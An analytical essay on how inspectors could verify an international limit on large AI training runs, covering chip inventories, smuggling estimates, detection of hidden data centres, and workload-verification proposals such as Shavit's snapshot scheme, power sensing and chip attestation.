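Suppose an agreement bans training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, and a developer wants to complete one secretly in 90 days. It uses H100 chips that each deliver 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the number of chips is:

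10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 3,200

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that a data centre with 5,000 H100s needs about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes. At that rate, a secret training run on 3,200 chips would need just under 4 megawatts. That is less than half of 1 per cent of the power of xAI's Colossus 2, which the research group Epoch AI ranked as the largest operating AI data centre in September 2026, at about 946 megawatts.

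The number of chips falls in proportion to the threshold, and a patient developer can reduce it further by taking longer:

| Size of run | Chips for 90 days | Power | Chips for one year | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 320 | 0.4 MW | 80 | 0.1 MW |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,200 | 3.9 MW | 790 | 1 MW |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 32,000 | 39 MW | 7,900 | 9.5 MW |

MIRI's ban begins at 10²⁴ FLOP, so inspectors would have to find clusters of a few hundred chips or fewer. Newer chips make the search harder because they use less power for the same work. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the work chips do per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. At that rate, the same run would need less than a sixth of the power after four years.

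### Ten ways to look

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, surveyed ten methods and suggested how a cheat might get round each one:

| Method | What it requires | Possible evasion |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite and aerial images | No consent from the suspected country | Building underground; pumping heat into a large body of water |
| Whistleblowers | No consent | Secrecy rules; a small staff |
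| Energy monitoring | No consent | Masking the load; building inside a power plant |
| Customs data | No consent | Making chips at home; using older chips |
| Financial intelligence | No consent | Buying through shell companies |
| Data centre inspections | Access to the site | Hiding hardware; falsifying logs |
| Chip factory inspections | Access to the site | Hiding production capacity |
| AI developer inspections | Access to the site | Hiding code; training in an unregistered organisation |
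| Chip location tracking | New or altered chips | Altering the chip; faking its location |
| Chips that report forbidden use | New or altered chips | Altering the chip's built-in software; spreading out the training |

Governments could start using the first eight methods with existing technology, though three of them require the suspected country to let inspectors in. The last two need hardware that engineers have not yet made secure. Wasil and colleagues think no single method is foolproof, but they expect a combination of methods to make up for the weaknesses of each.

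Scher and Thiergart recommend pursuing two ways of locating AI compute. The first relies on a registry, inspectors and cameras. They estimated in November 2024 that governments could set up the registry and count chips within a year, and jointly monitor the entrances of data centres within two years. The second relies on chips that report their own location, which would take two to four years to develop.

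### Building the inventory

Each member would first declare its data centres and the covered chips in them. Inspectors would then compare these declarations with what the industry had sold. Scher and colleagues propose collecting several years of sales records from chip makers such as Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, and from companies such as Dell and Supermicro that build the chips into servers. Inspectors might examine only a sample of the records. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and others, suppliers of other specialised equipment could help too, because a data centre needs many components besides chips.

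At each declared site, inspectors could check a random sample of serial numbers. If a company declares 20,000 chips and 200 are missing, checking 300 entries at random gives a 95 per cent chance of detecting at least one missing chip. Cameras and guarded entrances would help stop anyone removing chips between visits. Baker and his co-authors also suggest comparing each data centre with its building plans, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do with the buildings they visit. This could expose a hidden room full of undeclared chips.

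Counting boxes is not enough, because a box may not contain a working chip. In March 2026, US authorities arrested a co-founder of Super Micro Computer and two colleagues over servers allegedly diverted to China. The three allegedly used dummy equipment to pass audits, according to BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*.

New chips are easier to follow than old ones because few factories can make them. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 plants that fabricate advanced AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point to further bottlenecks in *How to Catch a GPU*. The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. These bottlenecks would help inspectors follow each chip to a registered data centre, as MIRI's draft requires. Wasil and colleagues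 add that inspectors could estimate a factory's maximum output from its floor area or number of printing machines.

Koopmanschap and Barten think this system would be technically sufficient today, because members could stop production at any factory they couldn't monitor. They exclude legal and commercial obstacles and do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

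If tracking of new chips worked, inspectors would need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. A late start would make this search much larger. Epoch AI found that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the world's stock grows at the same rate, a year-old inventory covers only about 40 per cent of the stock's computing power.

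### Chips that nobody can account for

Public estimates of the world's stock of AI chips show how much an inventory could establish without inspectors. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates how much of Nvidia's quarterly AI hardware revenue came from each chip model, then divides by estimated prices to get the number of chips. It compares the result with Nvidia's statement that it had shipped 7 million chips of its two main recent generations by October 2025.

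Analysts convert chips of different speeds to H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak speed by that of an H100. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* cautions that this unit ignores memory and software, which also affect how useful a chip is. The unit is good enough for estimating a country's capacity, but inspectors would need serial numbers to find a particular chip.

Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million leading AI chips in its data to the companies that own them. (These figures appear to be in H100-equivalents.) Epoch attributes about 1.1 million of the rest to China and 3.4 million to other owners, including some smaller companies it can name. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace most of these and leave about a million unaccounted for.

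Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is. Epoch AI has traced only 15 per cent of the stock to specific buildings, although it looked only for large sites. Its estimates can also change abruptly. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026), in April the group corrected an inconsistency that had inflated the world total by about a million H100-equivalents, or 5 per cent. A million H100s could carry out more than 300 runs like the one in the example at once. A verification body would need much more accurate estimates than outsiders can make from revenue, though access to company accounts should help.

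### How many chips smugglers have moved

Some of the missing chips are in China despite American export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total compute. The 90 per cent range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI's analysts reached this figure by blending two estimates. For the first, they added up the diverted or missing chips described in indictments and news reports, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. They then adjusted this total for false allegations and undetected smuggling, and got a median of 530,000. For the second, they estimated sales inside China by multiplying the number of dealers by the chips each one sold, which gave 700,000.

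The greatest uncertainty is how much smuggling goes undetected. The analysts assumed that investigators and journalists had detected between 10 and 80 per cent of all chip smuggling, with a median of 25 per cent. They based this partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may be a poor guide to chip smuggling.

Other estimates are similar. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. CNAS (2025) describes this as an extrapolation from known cases. An analyst at ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025 together. These estimates are not fully independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. ChinaTalk started from the think tank's figure, and Epoch AI adapted its model of the dealers.

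Trade statistics provide more independent evidence. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, though such gaps can also arise when customs officers classify goods differently.

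The case of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, shows the kind of discrepancy an inventory might reveal. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at its sites, according to a Bloomberg investigation quoted by Epoch AI. Nobody has proved that the other 50,000 went to China, but an inspector with both figures would at least know which company to question. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit trade, found in September that Megaspeed's ownership network may have ties to China. The group worked from six months of government records and believes its findings "almost certainly understate" the number of diverted chips.

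These chips may not be hidden from the Chinese government. Epoch AI notes that selling them inside China is legal, so dealers advertise and customers have little reason to conceal their purchases from Beijing. If China joined an agreement and wanted to comply, it could probably find and declare many of them. The estimates show how badly a supply chain leaks when nobody tracks each chip, but not how many chips a government could hide if it tried.

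### Chips made in China

Chinese-made chips are harder for foreigners to count because Huawei does not publish accounts comparable to Nvidia's. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* gives a reported target of 400,000 Huawei Ascend 910 chips for 2025, not a production figure, and notes that the chips tend to have many defects. Epoch AI also estimates from customs records that China holds about 10 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022, including chips it made itself, and the United States 72 per cent.

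Inspectors would need access to Chinese factories to replace such estimates with a count. They could check the factories' production records against deliveries of memory, which every advanced AI chip needs. Koopmanschap and Barten think that plants able to make the most advanced AI chips are too large and complex to build secretly, and expect this to remain true for some years.

### Searching for undeclared data centres

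If records leave chips unaccounted for, inspectors have to look for the buildings that might contain them. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably reveal a data centre of about 10,000 H100s, which draws 10 megawatts, if nobody has tried to hide it. The best clue is the cooling equipment, usually rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled machines, which look out of place beside a building of only 2,000 square metres. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like that of a hospital or hotel. A cluster of 100 chips fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

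The evidence for the 10-megawatt limit is thin. The researcher Joshua Clymer tested a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. It detected every data centre above 10 megawatts in his sample but missed all four below that size. One of the four had a capacity of 3.2 megawatts, close to what the 10²⁵ FLOP run would need. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on this single study and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

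Electricity records would not add much at this scale, because cryptocurrency mines, telephone exchanges and refrigerated warehouses draw steady power just as data centres do. By a 2023 estimate, between 10,000 and 30,000 known data centres draw more than 0.1 megawatts. Electricity data may be more useful for finding larger sites, and Scher and colleagues expect governments to share it more readily than other intelligence because it is less sensitive.

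A government trying to hide a site could do much better than these figures suggest. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think 100,000 would be difficult to conceal. Scher and Thiergart note that about 500 data centres worldwide already have more than 10 megawatts of capacity, so a government could hide its AI chips among ordinary computers there. It could also generate power off the grid. The US Navy, for example, operates at least 100 reactors, each producing tens of megawatts or more.

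Electricians, engineers and neighbours may notice and report a suspicious site that satellites miss, and an engineer may also know what it is for. Wasil and colleagues suggest paying whistleblowers, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. It gives them 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties that result from their information, and three people who exposed the misuse of customer money at the bank Merrill Lynch received $83 million. But an informer in an authoritarian country would run far greater risks, and the government could prevent employees from contacting inspectors. Inspectors could give staff a chance to speak by interviewing them regularly, if the government allowed it. Tracking where AI researchers work, as MIRI's draft would allow, could also provide clues.

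Small sites are again the hardest to find, because they employ fewer people who could report them. Even a good tip may only narrow the search to a few buildings, so Baker and his co-authors want inspectors to be able to visit suspected sites.

### Chips that report where they are

Inspectors could also locate a chip by timing its replies to a server. Each chip would contain a secret cryptographic key. A server at a known location would send the chip a random number, which the chip would sign with its key and return. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. Repeating the test from several servers would narrow down the area. An operator could delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but could not make it seem nearer.

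This attestation is imprecise, which may appeal to governments. It could confirm that a chip is in the country that declared it without revealing the exact site or requiring inspectors to enter the building.

The key is the weak point, because anyone who extracted it could install it in another computer at the declared location and move the real chip elsewhere. H100s already have such a key, but Scher and Thiergart think it is probably not secure against the most capable governments. In March 2026, a MIRI summary of their work still listed better tamper-proofing as something engineers had to develop.

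Even when secure chips are ready, they will take more than a year to make up most of the world's stock. A faster option is to seal existing chips in a tamper-proof case with a small trusted processor. Scher and Thiergart estimate that this would take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and install. But installers need physical access to the chips, so inspectors must find them first. The method also does not locate a stolen chip that its new owner keeps offline, because the body would notice only that the chip had stopped responding.

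### Training spread over many sites

The secret run in the example took place in one building, but a developer can also train a model across several sites. In a common method, each site trains its own copy of the model on different data and exchanges corrections to the weights with the other sites. Exchanging corrections less often reduces network traffic but makes training somewhat less efficient.

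Google trained early versions of its Gemini model across several data centres with fast links between them. Scher and Thiergart expect that governments could go further, for example by dividing 100,000 chips among 20 sites of 5,000. A government determined to cheat could easily afford this even if it made the run 30 per cent more expensive. In May 2025, Prime Intellect released INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion weights that it had refined by reinforcement learning on computers around the world. Much of this work was generating answers, which requires less communication than the first stage of training, so INTELLECT-2 does not show that a large run could be done entirely this way.

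MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes a related loophole in the institute's own draft agreement, which required registration only for sites with more than 16 H100s. An evader could spread thousands of chips across smaller sites. The draft banned linking these sites for training, but if inspectors found one, its owner could deny that it was part of a network.

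A MIRI researcher simulated such networks, extrapolating from published experiments to larger runs that nobody has tried. In response, MIRI extended registration to clusters with more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory, the amount on 16 H100s, so that an evader can't fill an unregistered site with slower chips that have plenty of memory. MIRI estimates that, with this change, secretly training one of the most advanced models would cost nearly twice as much and require five times as many sites.

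MIRI argues that a secret network for such a model would need tens of thousands of sites, that technicians would have to visit each one, and that it would be impossible to guarantee that none of them would report it. This argument is persuasive for a very large run but weaker for a smaller one. With 16 H100s at each site, the 10²⁵ FLOP run would need about 200 sites if slow connections caused no losses. Losses would increase the number, perhaps considerably. Each site would draw about 19 kilowatts, less than many fast chargers for electric cars. A network of several hundred sites would still give whistleblowers more opportunities than a single building, but satellites and power records would be almost useless for finding it.

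Scher and Thiergart therefore want inspectors to focus on tracking chips from the factory and to search for secret data centres only as a supplement. An evader has to obtain the same chips, however widely it spreads them.

### A trial inventory

In a country with a million H100-equivalents, inspectors would have to account for 99.7 per cent of them to leave fewer than 3,200 missing. For the 20.2 million in the world estimate, they would have to account for 99.98 per cent. Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million to remain untraced, which would mean accounting for 95 per cent of the world total. The higher figures are a demanding standard, because missing chips often belong to many owners who would not combine them for one run. But a body that fell well short of them could not rule out a secret run from its records alone.

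Governments could test how well inspectors find chips by running a trial inventory of the chips in one willing country, such as the United Kingdom or Singapore. One team would collect sales records and declarations, and check serial numbers at data centres. A second would search for the same sites using only satellite images, electricity data and customs records. A third would hide clusters of 100 to 10,000 chips, including a group of small sites linked by the internet. Wasil and colleagues recommend a similar contest on paper, in which one side invents ways to hide a data centre and the other tries to detect it.

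The organisers would publish what share of the chips the inspectors found, the smallest hidden cluster they detected, how many buildings they wrongly suspected, and how long the work took. If the inspectors lost track of 5 per cent of a million H100s, the missing 50,000 could complete a run of more than 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. If they lost only 0.3 per cent and found the hidden clusters of 3,000 chips, a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP would look much more realistic. A second count six months later would test whether the registry had kept up with sales and removals.

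If inspectors could not count the chips in a country that wanted their help, they would have little chance in one that did not. A successful count would be weaker evidence, because it would not prove that inspectors could find chips that the Chinese or American government had hidden.

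## Can they tell what the chips are doing without learning secrets?

An inspector who finds a data centre with 20,000 AI chips still does not know what the chips are computing. The operator might train a new model there this month and answer customers' questions next month, just by loading a different program. Researchers call the task of determining what the chips are doing "workload verification". It is difficult because the evidence that would show an honest operator is following the rules also contains much of what the operator wants to keep secret.

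### One cluster, many uses

Many computing jobs consist mostly of the multiplications that AI chips are built for. The same cluster can train a language model, run it for paying customers, forecast the weather and search satellite photographs for an army. A cloud company may rent out chips for all of these jobs in the same week.

Training and inference leave different traces. In a large training run, thousands of chips work in step for weeks and regularly exchange corrections to the weights. In inference, small groups of chips work separately, and their load rises and falls with demand. But a developer who wants to cheat can make the two harder to tell apart by adding pauses to a training run or keeping inference chips busy at night. Reinforcement learning makes them harder to tell apart even without cheating, because the model spends much of this stage generating answers, which is inference.

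A company could open its records to prove that its chips were used only to serve customers, but inspectors would then learn how many customers it had, how large its models were and how cheaply it ran them. Daley adds that they might discover where a country's computing bottlenecks lie and which sites do national-security work. Even a list of failed chips would help a rival judge how reliable the country's computing is.

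A government could withhold the most sensitive records, but inspectors might then miss a banned training run. If it opened the records of 18,000 chips and withheld those of 2,000 that do defence work, the 2,000 chips could perform about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days, six times the level at which MIRI's ban begins.

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines how technology with both civilian and military uses affects arms control. Daley uses its comparison of missile silos with biotechnology. A silo is large, fixed and easy to distinguish from anything civilian. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological agents, and it may be in a factory full of unrelated trade secrets. An AI data centre is as visible as a silo, but its use is as hard to determine as a fermenter's.

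### The trade-off between transparency and security

The political scientists Coe and Vaynman explain in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) why this problem can prevent an agreement. Under an arms-control deal, the inspected state must be open enough for the other side to detect cheating, but closed enough that the other side does not gain a military advantage from what it sees. If no level of openness meets both conditions, the two states will keep arming even though a deal would have left both better off.

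Their mathematical model begins with a deal that has no inspections, in which one state relies on its spies to watch the other. The watched state will comply only if:

δ × [λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ δ × λ × (W − V) − k

Here λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other state detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the largest reward the other state can offer for compliance, which the cheat would lose. W − V is how much more successful arming would be worth than being caught and punished, k is the cost of trying, and δ is slightly below 1 because future gains count for less. The left side is the cheat's expected loss, and the right side is its expected gain.

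Suppose that λ is 5 per cent, S is 10, W − V is 50, k is 1, and δ is close enough to 1 to ignore. The expected gain is 1.5, so spies need about an 11 per cent chance of detecting an attempt in each period. If they can't achieve that, the watched state has to admit inspectors, who raise τ but may also learn things that would help in a war. If W − V were 500 instead, the expected gain would be 24, and even certain detection would not deter cheating, because the cheater could lose only 10. A government that expected a permanent lead would be in this position.

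Coe and Vaynman find the trade-off in three periods that together account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming in the past two centuries. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections although it had nothing to hide, because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain feared that inspectors would discover its military weaknesses, while France would not accept limits on Germany without inspections. The most successful agreement of that time covered only large warships, which spies could count. In the Cold War, the superpowers mostly limited weapons that each could monitor from outside, and agreed to inspections in the rare cases where they had little to reveal.

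Other scholars put more weight on domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic opponents have influence mainly because the trade-off is usually severe, which leads each government to refuse the monitoring that would satisfy the other's hawks. If they are right, tools that reveal less would make agreements easier, but if domestic politics matters more in its own right, opponents could object to the new tools too.

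### Shavit's scheme

Most current proposals for checking AI workloads build on a scheme from Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* The scheme is meant to let inspectors reconstruct what a chip did months earlier without seeing the developer's data or model.

Each chip's built-in software would briefly freeze the chip at random moments and copy the part of the model's weights in its memory. The operator would keep this snapshot, while the chip would keep only a hash, a short code calculated from it. The operator could not later substitute other weights, because they would give a different hash. The moments have to be random because an operator who knew the time could swap in harmless weights just before.

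An inspector can't tell anything from a fragment of the weights alone. But training produces those exact numbers only from a particular combination of starting point, data sequence and settings. The developer would therefore keep a full record of each run, including copies of the whole model saved at regular intervals. When inspectors found a hash on a chip, the developer would have to produce the record of the run it came from.

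Inspectors would test the record by recomputing parts of it. They would choose two successive copies of the model, repeat the training from the earlier copy on the recorded data, and check whether the result approximately matched the later copy. The match can't be exact because tiny hardware errors accumulate. Computer scientists had already developed this method, called proof of learning, to settle who owns a model.

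Suppose a developer divides its record into 1,000 segments and falsifies 50 of them to hide forbidden data. If recomputing a false segment always exposes it, checking 10 segments at random gives a 40 per cent chance of finding a false one, and checking 60 gives a 95 per cent chance. Recomputing 60 segments takes 6 per cent of the original run's computing. The developer also has to store 1,000 copies of the model, each possibly terabytes in size. Shavit expects developers to accept an overhead of 1 per cent much more readily than one of 20 per cent.

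The record of a training run contains everything a rival would want to steal, so inspectors would at first receive only its hashes. The recomputing would take place on a small cluster of chips that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. Inspectors would learn whether the record matched the hashes and whether the run broke the rules.

The scheme can reveal a run's total FLOP, its training data and the resulting model's abilities, so it could support several kinds of agreement. But Shavit presented it as a list of problems to solve, not a finished system. Researchers have found ways to fake a record that passes proof-of-learning tests, and a government might spend more than the cost of the original run on a good forgery. Developers could make forgery harder by committing to their data and settings before training starts, but this does not suit reinforcement learning, where much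 of the data is generated during the run.

Weather models and other scientific programs run on the same chips and have no weights to save. Shavit knew of no simple way to recognise such jobs, so he would exempt some chips until someone finds a way. Software restrictions on chips can also fail. Nvidia once used its chips' built-in software to slow down cryptocurrency mining, but miners found ways round it.

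### How many chips to check

Inspectors do not need to examine every chip. The previous section's example of a secret run of 10²⁵ FLOP used 3,200 chips for 90 days. If these were among 100,000 declared chips, they would be 3.2 per cent of the total. Each chip chosen at random then has a 96.8 per cent chance of being innocent, and the chance that 100 such chips include at least one from the run is:

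1 − 0.968¹⁰⁰ ≈ 96 per cent

This calculation assumes that the 100,000 chips include the ones in the run, since inspectors cannot draw a chip that is missing from the list. The choice must also be random, and the operator must not be able to swap chips after learning which ones the inspectors want. Every chip in the run must also carry evidence that its owner can't erase and that inspectors will recognise. If only half of them did, the chance of detection would fall to 80 per cent, and if the operator used exempt chips, it would be zero.

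Shavit's formula allows for chips that happen not to have saved a snapshot. Where the run lasts as long as the interval between inspections, the number of chips to check is:

s ≥ log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − q × (1 − e^(−fT)))

Here p is the desired chance of detection, q is the share of chips in the run, f is the average number of snapshots a day and T is the length of the run in days. With an average of one snapshot every ten days, a chip used for 30 days has a 95 per cent chance of carrying at least one. If 3.2 per cent of the chips are in the run, inspectors would need to check 75 chips for a 90 per cent chance of catching it.

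Smaller runs require many more checks. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would need only 320 chips for 90 days. Checking 100 of the 100,000 chips would then give a 27 per cent chance of finding at least one used in the run, and inspectors would have to check about 1,000 to get back to 96 per cent. They also have to allow for snapshots taken before a run passes the threshold, because these can't show that it did. Shavit therefore promises reliable detection only for runs of at least twice the threshold.

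Shavit estimated that inspectors would need to make about 232,000 checks a year worldwide to have a 90 per cent chance of catching a run of 10²⁵ FLOP within 30 days of its end. If an inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, 232 inspectors would be enough, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. Shavit assumed 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, which is more computing power than the 20.2 million H100-equivalents in the recent world estimate, so the number of inspectors still looks manageable. The greater difficulty is that today's chips do not save the snapshots.

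### The six-layer framework

In July 2025, Mauricio Baker of RAND, an American research organisation, and four co-authors combined Shavit's ideas and many others into a single framework. Their working paper, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, draws on 18 interviews with experts. It covers work that uses thousands of chips for several months, so it is not designed to enforce a limit as low as MIRI's.

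Suppose a company declares that its 20,000 chips spent a month answering customers' questions. Inspectors must confirm that the chips did this work and that the work was allowed, for example that the model had passed any required safety tests. They must also confirm that the chips did nothing else that month and that the company has no hidden chips. A company that wants to cheat will exploit the weakest of these checks, so the chance of catching it is roughly the chance that the weakest check works.

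Baker and his co-authors describe six layers, each of which could in principle carry out all four checks by itself:

| Layer | Evidence | Main weakness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Signed records of each job | Skilled attackers can break them | Partly built; not secure against a government |
| Network taps | Samples of the data that chips exchange | The best version needs redesigned equipment | Needs research and new devices |
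| Physical sensors | Power use and similar measurements, with some jobs recomputed | Imprecise; records may be fake | Needs research and testing |
| Whistleblowers | Reports from staff | A small, loyal team may stay silent | Could start soon |
| Interviews | Contradictions between employees' answers | Staff may lie well | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Spies, hacking and intercepted messages | Other countries can't easily check it | Already in use |

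The last three layers rely on the difficulty of keeping many people quiet. Meta listed 529 contributors to its Llama 3 models, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini. Employees could privately read some of their company's declarations and tell inspectors if anything was false. To protect trade secrets, inspectors would ask only questions both sides had agreed on. These layers also support the technical ones, because a government that wants to tamper with thousands of chips needs people to do it. The three layers will weaken if AI systems take over more of the work.

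Baker and his co-authors found a plausible answer to every way of cheating that they identified, but they expect that governments could get round the technical layers until engineers make substantial progress. The layers are also not fully independent, because network taps and sensors both need trusted clusters to analyse what they record. If the clusters failed, both layers would be damaged. The framework is most useful for finding gaps in a proposed agreement, and does not show that six working systems could be built soon.

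### Limits on the links between chips

Inspectors could make large training runs impractical instead of watching what the chips do. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips. The chips within a group would keep their fast links, but the links between groups would be very slow.

Suppose the agreement limits each group of chips to sending one megabyte a second. A group generating 100,000 tokens of text a second, at four bytes each, would send only 0.4 megabytes a second. But to train a model with 200 billion weights across several groups in the ordinary way, each group would have to send a correction for every weight. At two bytes each, the corrections would total 400 gigabytes and take more than four and a half days to send. A normal training run needs many thousands of such exchanges.

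Inspectors would learn how the operator has wired the building, but nothing about its models or customers. They would need to enter the site and make sure nobody added a cable later. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could do this with small changes to existing equipment. The operator could no longer use its chips for other work that needs fast links, including permitted training.

The limit shows only that one way of training is impractical. A group of 128 H100s alone could still perform about 4 × 10²³ FLOP in 90 days. Methods that exchange corrections less often, or compress them, would also make slow links matter less. In reinforcement learning, the groups could generate answers separately and send them to a site that does the rest of the training. This is one of the cheaper and more private options, but inspectors would have to lower the speed limit as training methods improved.

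### Recording network traffic

Network taps copy some of the data that chips send each other, so inspectors can compare it with the declared job. If the company says it is running a finished model but the traffic contains updates to the model's weights, the declaration is false. To catch every undeclared job, the taps would have to cover the links between individual chips, which would require manufacturers to redesign equipment that they now build closely around the chips. Taps between servers are easier to add but miss more undeclared jobs.

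The copies could contain pieces of the model and customers' data, so they would have to stay on the site or go to a trusted cluster. If the chips encrypt their traffic, the operator must also share the key with the device that reads the traffic. A tap could itself be used for spying or sabotage. Baker and his co-authors suggest that both countries use the same simple, published design, keep the devices off the internet and take apart a random sample of them.

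*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a single gateway where the data centre connects to the outside world. The gateway would record a hash and the time for everything that entered or left. Inspectors could later pick a period and ask the operator to show that its declared jobs account for the traffic in that period.

A gateway would be much simpler to install than taps on every server. The hashes would hide the content, though their timing would show when the site was busy. But a training run can go on for weeks inside a building while sending little data out, and an employee could carry the finished weights away on a disk. Inspectors would also have to account for the chips' computing time and control what people took out. The proposal is a schematic design, so its cost and reliability are unknown.

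### Measuring power

Power meters can show whether chips did much more work than their owner declared. Inspectors estimate how much electricity the declared jobs should have used and check whether the meters recorded more. Baker and his co-authors would also look for jobs that seem unnecessarily slow, since the operator might have been running something else at the same time.

Small errors in the estimate matter at this scale. If inspectors can account for 95 per cent of the work of 20,000 H100s, the remaining 5 per cent is the work of 1,000 chips, which could perform about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days. To reduce the error, inspectors might need a sensor on every chip, which would mean making and installing millions. One sensor per server rack would cost less but be less precise.

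Power readings do not contain weights or data, but they show when a company is busy. To interpret them, inspectors must also know how efficiently the company runs its models, and companies guard that information closely. A company can hide undeclared work by overstating how much power its declared jobs need.

Researchers began to test these limits in 2026. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) used mathematics and a benchmark to study how far power measurements can restrict hidden work. In November, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reported measurements of the electric current supplied to an Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100, using sensors from Amodo. A related data set contains measurements of the current during training, inference and other programs. It includes periods of training hidden within declared inference, a realistic way to cheat,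 so researchers can use it to compare detection methods. But a government that controlled thousands of chips would have many more ways to disguise a run than an experimenter with one chip.

### Attestation by the chips

The chip itself is the most direct source of information about its work. Under attestation, it would sign a statement for each job, for example that it trained a certain model with certain code and data. Secure boot would allow the chip to start only with approved software, so an operator could not simply switch off the reporting. Confidential Computing encrypts the data and lets only an agreed program use them. Inspectors could then test a model without seeing its weights or showing the developer the test questions.

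Some of the technology for checking chips without learning secrets already works. Nvidia's H100 has Confidential Computing, and Huawei has announced or built its own version. The UK AI Security Institute piloted confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy tools. The pilot shows that an inspector can test a model in private, but the participants wanted it to succeed, so it doesn't show that the system would withstand a hostile owner.

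*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still rates attestation of AI workloads as "requires R&D". It reports that Confidential Computing on AI chips did not yet support jobs spread over several chips, while the largest training runs use thousands. That report relies on an older source, and Nvidia had suggested that its next generation of chips would remove the limit, so the problem may already be smaller.

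Security is harder to fix. Baker and his co-authors cite 55 weaknesses researchers found in 2024 in related Intel and AMD technologies. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high official rating. A government has far more resources and unlimited physical access to the chips it owns. Shavit therefore wants inspectors to check a sample of chips for signs of tampering. Owners who did not want inspectors in their buildings could send these chips to a neutral site.

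A flaw in a chip's circuits usually stays there for the chip's whole life. In an example from Baker and his co-authors, replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Attestation could eventually give the most exact evidence of any method, but rivals who distrust each other's chips have little reason to rely on it today.

### A checking facility trusted by both sides

Shavit's recomputing and the analysis of recorded traffic both need a place where inspectors can use secret material without taking it away. In the arrangement Baker and his co-authors describe, the inspecting country would supply the computers and protect them from tampering. The inspected country would control the room around them, block radio signals, search people on the way out and allow only an agreed amount of information to leave, perhaps a one-word verdict on whether the run complied.

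The facility could show whether a record is genuine and whether a model passes an agreed test. If strict limits applied to what information could leave, it would reveal little else. But an inspector learns little from a very short answer. If the answer is "failed", the inspector will want to know why, and answering each further question could expose more.

The facility needs only a small share of the computing power it checks, but both countries have to trust every part of it. If a Chinese company trained its model on Huawei chips, American inspectors might want to recompute the run on other hardware in case Huawei had tampered with its chips, and the company would then have to rewrite its code. The inspectors could instead imitate a Huawei chip in software, but one expert Baker interviewed estimated that imitating AI chips takes about 10,000 times as much computing as running them normally.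 Scher and Thiergart call such shared computing facilities "a tall order", and no two rival governments have built one.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

Zero-knowledge proofs, which are cryptographic proofs that keep a model and its data hidden, might remove the need for a shared facility. Both sides could publish and study the mathematics, so neither would have to trust the other's chips.

The obstacle is that a proof takes so much computing. In 2023, Shavit judged that such methods could not yet handle the largest training runs. In 2024, researchers at the University of Waterloo in Canada presented zkLLM, a system that took up to 15 minutes to prove a single pass through a language model with 13 billion weights. A modern chip can do the pass in about a second or less, so the proof took roughly a thousand times as long or more.

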